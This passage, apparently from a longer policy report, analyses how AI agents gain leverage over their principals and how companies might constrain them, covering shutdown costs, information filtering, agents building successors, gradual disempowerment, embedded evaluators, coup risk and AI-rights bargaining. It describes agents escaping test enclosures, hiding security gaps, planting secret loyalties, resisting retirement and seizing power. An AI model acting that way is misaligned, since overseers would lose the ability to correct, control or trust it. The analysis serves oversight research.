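The 35-second shutdown limits how much an agent can do once somebody has decided to stop it, but doesn't affect what the company loses afterwards. That loss influences whether anyone gives the order and how long they stick to it. The second insurer would still lose $20,000 a day for six months after stopping its agent, even if it installed an equally fast switch. An employee there who suspected a small fault would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

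OpenAI was evidently able to stop for eleven days. It also gave up some finished work, because it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. In August it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. We can't tell from these pauses whether it could stop for six months.

How much a company loses by stopping depends partly on its competitors. A company that stops alone falls behind, but it loses much less if its rivals stop too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause together with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. Customer demand also matters. That same month, demand for the new Astra model was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped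 accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. An engineer can cut the time a shutdown takes from hours to seconds, but reducing the losses from staying stopped requires spare staff, other suppliers or an agreement with competitors.

### Agents that decide what people see

An agent can be easy to replace and still have great power over its principal if it controls what the principal knows. Emerson observed in a footnote that in experiments on communication networks, where people can send messages only along certain links, the participants depend on one another for information. Eunuchs who controlled access to an emperor had this kind of power. Companies now give it to AI agents that summarise reports, filter messages and draft replies.

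Suppose a manager receives 400 complaints a week and an agent picks out 20 to read. Eight of the 400 are about the agent's own mistakes. The agent ranks these low, perhaps because its training favoured cheerful summaries, so the manager never sees them. Because the audit's evidence came through the agent, it will record a small loss and no need to replace the agent.

The manager can fix this by also reading 20 complaints chosen at random. The sample has about a 34 percent chance of including at least one of the eight in any week, and about an 81 percent chance over four weeks. Separate software has to choose the sample, because an agent choosing it could leave out the same complaints.

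Random samples work less well for drafts, because the manager can't sample replies the agent didn't write. Instead, the manager could answer a few complaints before looking at the agent's drafts and then compare the two. If the manager's answers have become hard to tell apart from the drafts, the agent may have learned the manager's judgement, or the manager may have adopted the agent's.

### Agents that help to build their successors

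Replacing an agent usually means waiting for a better model. If the current models help to build that model, the principal depends on them even for their replacement. The Mamluks reached a similar position when they took over the buying and training of new Mamluks. An AI model can help by writing the training software, producing or grading the next model's training examples, and testing the result. It can influence its successor without having any goal for it. For example, if it consistently misses one kind of error when grading examples, the next model may learn to make that error.

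The same problem affects safety checks. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the enclosures in which it trains and evaluates new ones. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. It is much better to discover these gaps through tests than through an accident, but a model that had a reason to keep one open could leave it out of its findings, and people might not find it themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, although people outside the company also reviewed the assessment.

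It is hard to establish how much AI development the models now do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, apparently regards this as ordinary business. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

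In its audit, a developer could add a row for the work of building its next model. The row would record how much longer that work would take with only people and last year's tools, and who could check the result without using the current model. Keeping an older, well-studied model for some of the checking would help, if it could still interpret what the newer one was doing.

### Losing influence when no agent seeks power

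In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies rather than a single company. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take it from them.

They first explain why these institutions serve people reasonably well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people to work, think and pay taxes, which protects people even when they aren't trying to steer anything. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Businesses need customers with money, and most people get their money by working.

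If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the need disappears. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Firms that hand decisions to AI outcompete firms that insist on close human supervision.
2. Because people expect further automation, they and their employers invest less in human skills, which makes the next round of automation harder to avoid.
3. Workers lose income and can no longer threaten to strike.
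4. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so the state becomes less likely to correct the economy.

In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions because the institutions depend on them. Denying AI agents property would block only the part of the story in which AI systems themselves control a growing share of resources. It would not prevent the five steps above, because an agent that owns nothing can still replace a worker. The second step also explains how the wholesaler's replacement times could grow from year to year even though nothing about its agents had changed.

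One reply is that earlier machines also destroyed jobs, yet labour's share of income hardly changed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to decide when and how to use them, as calculators did, whereas AI may take over those decisions too. The stable share is good evidence about past technology, but not about what happens when machines can do almost everything.

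*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, which this scenario shares with similar ones, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, new laws or a collapse in demand, any of which might slow AI's progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect growing corporate influence to weaken such resistance, but they don't show that corporations would always win. Even if AI's progress were interrupted, people might already have lost skills they would need to take the work back.

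*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the danger through people losing their jobs and becoming unable to afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the response would have to be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would address poverty but do less to preserve people's influence, because people who live on payments from a state that doesn't need them have little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but their share of economic decisions shrinks, relative disempowerment.

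Loyal AI agents could also help by warning their principals in time, but a firm that received the warning would still face competitors who ignored it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They base their forecast on incentives, and its later steps are much less certain than the competitive pressure it starts from.

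### When safety rests on limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

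A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) made a similar argument, basing its view of the risk partly on the limited capabilities of the models of that time, which were far weaker. Such an argument can be correct each time it is made and still not hold for the next model.

Somebody also has to measure how capable a model is, which is getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capability from the results. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends and information from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated,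 so models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

If a company's agents have no memory, money or outside ties and have never caused serious harm, that is weak evidence that denial works, because the same agents might have lacked the ability to cause serious harm even with those things. To find out what denial contributes, the company would have to test its barriers against the most capable model available, as OpenAI did with its enclosures, and repeat the test whenever a better model appeared. It should also repeat the dependence audit each time. Companies give more capable agents more of the work, so agents are likely to become hardest to replace just as companies can no longer count on the agents' limitations to prevent harm.

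## Choosing what to add: several overseers, payment or rights

A company that relies on its agents will want more protection than it gets from denying them resources, memory and independent standing. It could have more people oversee the agents, pay the agents for behaving well, or let them own property and make contracts. It also has to decide whom the agents should depend on, because agents that depend on one person make that person more powerful.

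### One master or many

Medieval kings who could not buy an army had to bargain for one. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in both regions in the 8th century, but later in the Middle Ages Christian kings increasingly outlasted Muslim sultans.

Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised troops. European kings relied on lords who held land in return for military service and could demand concessions in exchange for that service. Sultans imported slave soldiers, so they needed local elites less, and those elites had little to bargain with. They suggest this may explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced a king and limited his successors' powers, happened in England and not in Egypt. If they are right,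 sultans became less secure partly because their soldiers depended on them alone, which left them little reason to win over the local elites who might have helped keep them on the throne.

This argument's main weakness is that the two regions differed in more than their armies. European kingdoms increasingly let the eldest son inherit, which left fewer rivals with a good claim, while many Muslim dynasties left the succession open. Pipes also found that dynasties turned to slave soldiers when their existing troops had become unreliable, so some sultans were probably insecure before they bought slave soldiers. The figures fit the idea that sharing power can protect a ruler, but they don't prove that slave armies shortened reigns.

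Forethought fears that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person could make leaders far less dependent on other people. The chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until some of these systems ran part of an army. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

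A country could lose much of its protection against a coup by replacing human commanders with robots. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader needs ten army units for a coup and each commander has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If the commanders decide independently, all ten obey only about 11 percent of the time. If the units are robots running one model that is equally likely to obey, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the leader's chance is about 80 percent. Buying the robots from two suppliers whose models decide independently would reduce it to 64 percent, still far above the 11 percent for human commanders.

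Denying such agents resources, memory and independent standing makes them more useful to the plotter, because an agent with no ties outside its principal's service has nobody to report an illegal order to.

### Agents that answer to the law

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law as well as orders, and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or bypass security. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

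How well these safeguards work depends much on their details. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders. In another, an AI engineer refuses only what is illegal, so it will follow an order to give the next model a secret loyalty if no law forbids that. A leader with enough power could also remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that leaders cannot abolish all of them alone, and that even powerful people have reason to support limits on one another while nobody knows who would win.

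Agents that put the law first will sometimes refuse an order from their principal, so they are less loyal in that respect. A company that wants protection from its own future managers should accept this.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Someone has to check that the training worked. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss the damage a disloyal model could do inside the company long before its release, for instance by corrupting its successor. Testers also can't learn from the model alone how closely the company monitors its models or how it reacts to warnings, and the danger depends partly on both.

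AI companies have therefore begun to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given METR staff access similar to an employee's. The team of six has company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

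In November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of the agreements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
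|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models in training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope, for four months | Findings and an account of the limits on its work, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
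| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests for behaviour such as deception, for six weeks | Findings, on OpenAI's general terms |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Findings, on OpenAI's general terms |

OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

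The limits soon caused a dispute. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had secured the right to publicly describe the limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might never hear of such a disagreement.

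METR's work on Anthropic shows what evaluators can add and what limits them. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the confidential version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders thus learned that the public wording had been somewhat misleading, but they could not see most of the evidence.

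Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. The terms Anthropic announced a month later don't remove the last objection. The Qing court had a similar problem, since the bondservants who supervised its eunuchs answered to the emperor and could hardly restrain him. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

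Evaluators like these can make it harder for an agent to seize anything unnoticed, but they can't stop a company that ignores their findings. Stopping it would require a regulator or court with the power to act on those findings.

### A game in which rights make peace pay

Overseers try to stop AI systems that attempt to seize control, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give the systems a reason not to try. They have in mind future systems that are about as capable as people and have different goals from ours. People could switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might need nothing from us.

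Their game starts under present law, where AI systems are property:

1. People and AI systems each choose whether to attack or to leave the other alone. People attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AI systems attack by taking power from people for good.
2. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, the conflict destroys much of what they were fighting over, and each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.
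3. Each side compares its options. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. Against an attacker, it brings 1,000 instead of nothing.
4. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both would have preferred peace.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The company that decides whether to shut down a slightly disloyal system also gains from replacing it but bears only part of the risk, because everyone else shares the danger if the system fights back. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

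Lawmakers might instead forbid people from deleting AI systems or changing their goals. Suppose this makes obeying people worth 1,500 to the systems and leaves people with 3,500. The systems then obey, because fighting would get them only 1,000, and people keep using them.

However, this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to share. The systems need more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999. People would do better to leave the systems alone and get 3,000, but the systems would then do better by attacking. The systems also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would gain by breaking it.

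Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts, because both sides gain from a trade. An AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but it could not enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, since the victor would control the courts or have destroyed them. The systems would also need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them.

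In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so both now prefer to keep trading.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for AI systems, 0 for people |
| AI systems trade | 0 for AI systems, 5,000 for people | More than 5,000 each |

They cite some evidence that trade has this effect on people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and this made them more likely to vote for peace. The trial is the better evidence, since peace in the Indian cities may have led to more trade rather than the reverse. We can't infer from either study what AI systems would do.

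### Where the bargain could break

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the last table. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so rights keep the peace only if each side trusts that the other also wants peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides the same expectations.

The result also depends on how much future trades count. Their simple model values a distant trade as much as one today, and they say that discounting the future would in general just require more trades. But more trades can make up for only a very small discount. If each trade has a 1 percent chance of being the last, the whole series is worth 3 / 0.01 = 300 on average, far less than 5,000. Trade beats attack only if that chance is below 0.06 percent. If trades are daily, this limit allows roughly a one-in-five chance per year that trade will end,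 but if they are yearly, it allows only a 0.06 percent chance.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing left to trade, but they think this could take longer than many expect. Suppose an AI system can do 100 analyses or 10 inspections in an hour, and a person can do one of either. The system gives up ten analyses for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. If the system trades five analyses for each inspection the person does, both gain, even though the system is better at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage. It ensures that some trade is worthwhile, but people may still earn too little to live on, especially if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

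Supporters of AI rights also make a less formal case for freedom. An AI system that wants paperclips can buy them if it is allowed to own property. Otherwise it has to steal them, escape, or pretend not to want them. Systems that could not yet take over the world would have reason to accept a lawful way of getting what they want, and people could keep other safeguards in place.

Critics reply that such a system would get even more paperclips if it could also cheat its customers or secretly release a disease that removed its competitors, so it will look for ways around the rules wherever people set them. Supporters answer that people with very different aims usually live together peacefully, and that wars come more from failed bargaining than from differences in aims. Critics suspect that much of this peace depends on a human desire to fit in, and that a strong enough AI system would bargain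 by extortion.

Both sides could be right about different systems, because owning property can raise both the value of peaceful work to an agent and its chance of seizing power successfully. The agent in the earlier arithmetic values service at 10, a successful seizure at 100 and a failed one at nothing. With a 15 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 15, so the agent makes it. If rights make peaceful work worth 20, the agent stays peaceful. But if it spends its earnings on computers and helpers that raise its chance of success above 20 percent, it attempts the seizure. Limiting how much the agent could own would reduce this danger, but would also make its rights worth less.

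Rights are also hard to withdraw, and the scheme depends on that. AI systems have little reason to count on long-term trade if a legislature can cancel all their contracts next year, but if it can't, people may be unable to correct a mistake. A trial with a fixed end date, such as Delaware's proposed test of AI-run companies, would let rights expire on schedule. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, trade prevents conflict only when nobody knows which trade will be the last. If AI systems expected to lose their rights on a certain day, they would have reason to attack before then.

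### Paying for particular acts

A principal can pay an agent for specific behaviour without giving it general rights. In many proposed deals with AI systems, the agent would admit that its goals differ from its developer's, or report a security weakness instead of exploiting it. In return, the developer might donate to a cause the agent chooses, preserve the agent's weights, or give it resources later.

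For the agent with a 15 percent chance of success, the payment must be worth more than 5 to make up the difference between 10 and 15. If the agent thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the company will pay, the company must offer more than 10. If the agent thinks the chance is 10 percent, the company must offer more than 50. A company that people and agents trust can therefore offer much less.

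A company could make its promise more credible in several ways:

- It can hand the money to an outside trustee before the agent acts, with written conditions for paying it out.
- It can name a charity as the beneficiary. The agent cannot sue, but in many legal systems the charity could.
- It can start with small promises, keep them, and let evaluators publish the record. This matters most for a stateless agent, which cannot remember whether the company paid last time.
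- It can reserve a special phrase for genuine offers. Without one, an agent that knows about staged tests could take any offer for another test. The phrase helps only if the company never uses it in a test and the agent has learned this in training.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Such a policy gives an agent that wants to survive less reason to fear retirement. But the agent cannot enforce the promise, which lapses if the company closes.

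Payment also creates problems. If a company rewards agents for confessing to disloyal goals, it may teach them to invent some. An agent that wants nothing the company can offer will ignore the deal. Payment's main advantage over property rights is that the company can choose a form that would do little to help the agent seize power, such as a donation to a hospital, which doesn't buy the agent computers.

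### Would it be wrong to design a willing servant?

A developer could try to avoid paying by training an agent to want nothing except to serve. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) argues that this would wrong the agent if it had moral status, meaning that it mattered for its own sake. Because many people doubt that current AI systems have moral status, Bales considers possible future systems that are about as sophisticated as people, enjoy their work, do nothing immoral and could leave at any time.

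Even so, Bales thinks their makers would impair their autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves. A servant that cleans only because someone else wants a clean room has no aims of its own. Bales compares it to a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. The servant's origin also matters, because its makers created it as a tool. Bales grants that everyone's desires have outside causes, but no maker gave ordinary people their desires to make them useful.

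The obvious reply is that these servants are happy and benefit from their work. Bales also answers Steve Petersen, who distrusts gut reactions against AI servitude because such reactions have a poor record. Bales responds that the judgement survives reflection and that instinctive sympathy has also driven moral progress. Bartek Chomanski thinks the trouble with the devoted wife is her obsession, not her servility. Bales disagrees, but the argument rests on a disputed theory that a person's autonomy depends partly on other people and on how the person came to have certain desires.

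Bales claims only that we have a moral reason not to make such servants, and other reasons might outweigh it. Denying an agent resources, memory and independent standing would strengthen the objection, because Bales's servants are free to leave and an agent denied all three has nowhere to go.

### Comparing the four policies

| Policy | What it changes in the agent's choice | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
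| Denial | Leaving becomes worth less, and often serving does too | The agent's job gives it the means to seize something, and the principal can't do without it |
| Divided oversight | A seizure is less likely to succeed | The company narrows the overseers' access or ignores them, or the overseers share a blind spot |
| Payment | Serving becomes worth more | The agent doubts the promise, doesn't want the reward, or uses it to prepare a seizure |
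| Rights | Peaceful work and leaving both become worth more | The agent's wealth makes a seizure more likely to succeed, or people run out of things to trade |

Divided oversight is the best addition for the agents that companies use now. It works without anyone knowing what an agent wants, and it is the only one of the four that also restrains a principal who gives illegal orders. Companies can try small payments alongside it, as long as they keep their word. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights applies to systems that people can no longer reliably switch off, and they don't think today's systems have reached that point. But OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests that developers should test how reliably they can switch their systems off before assuming they have time to decide about rights.
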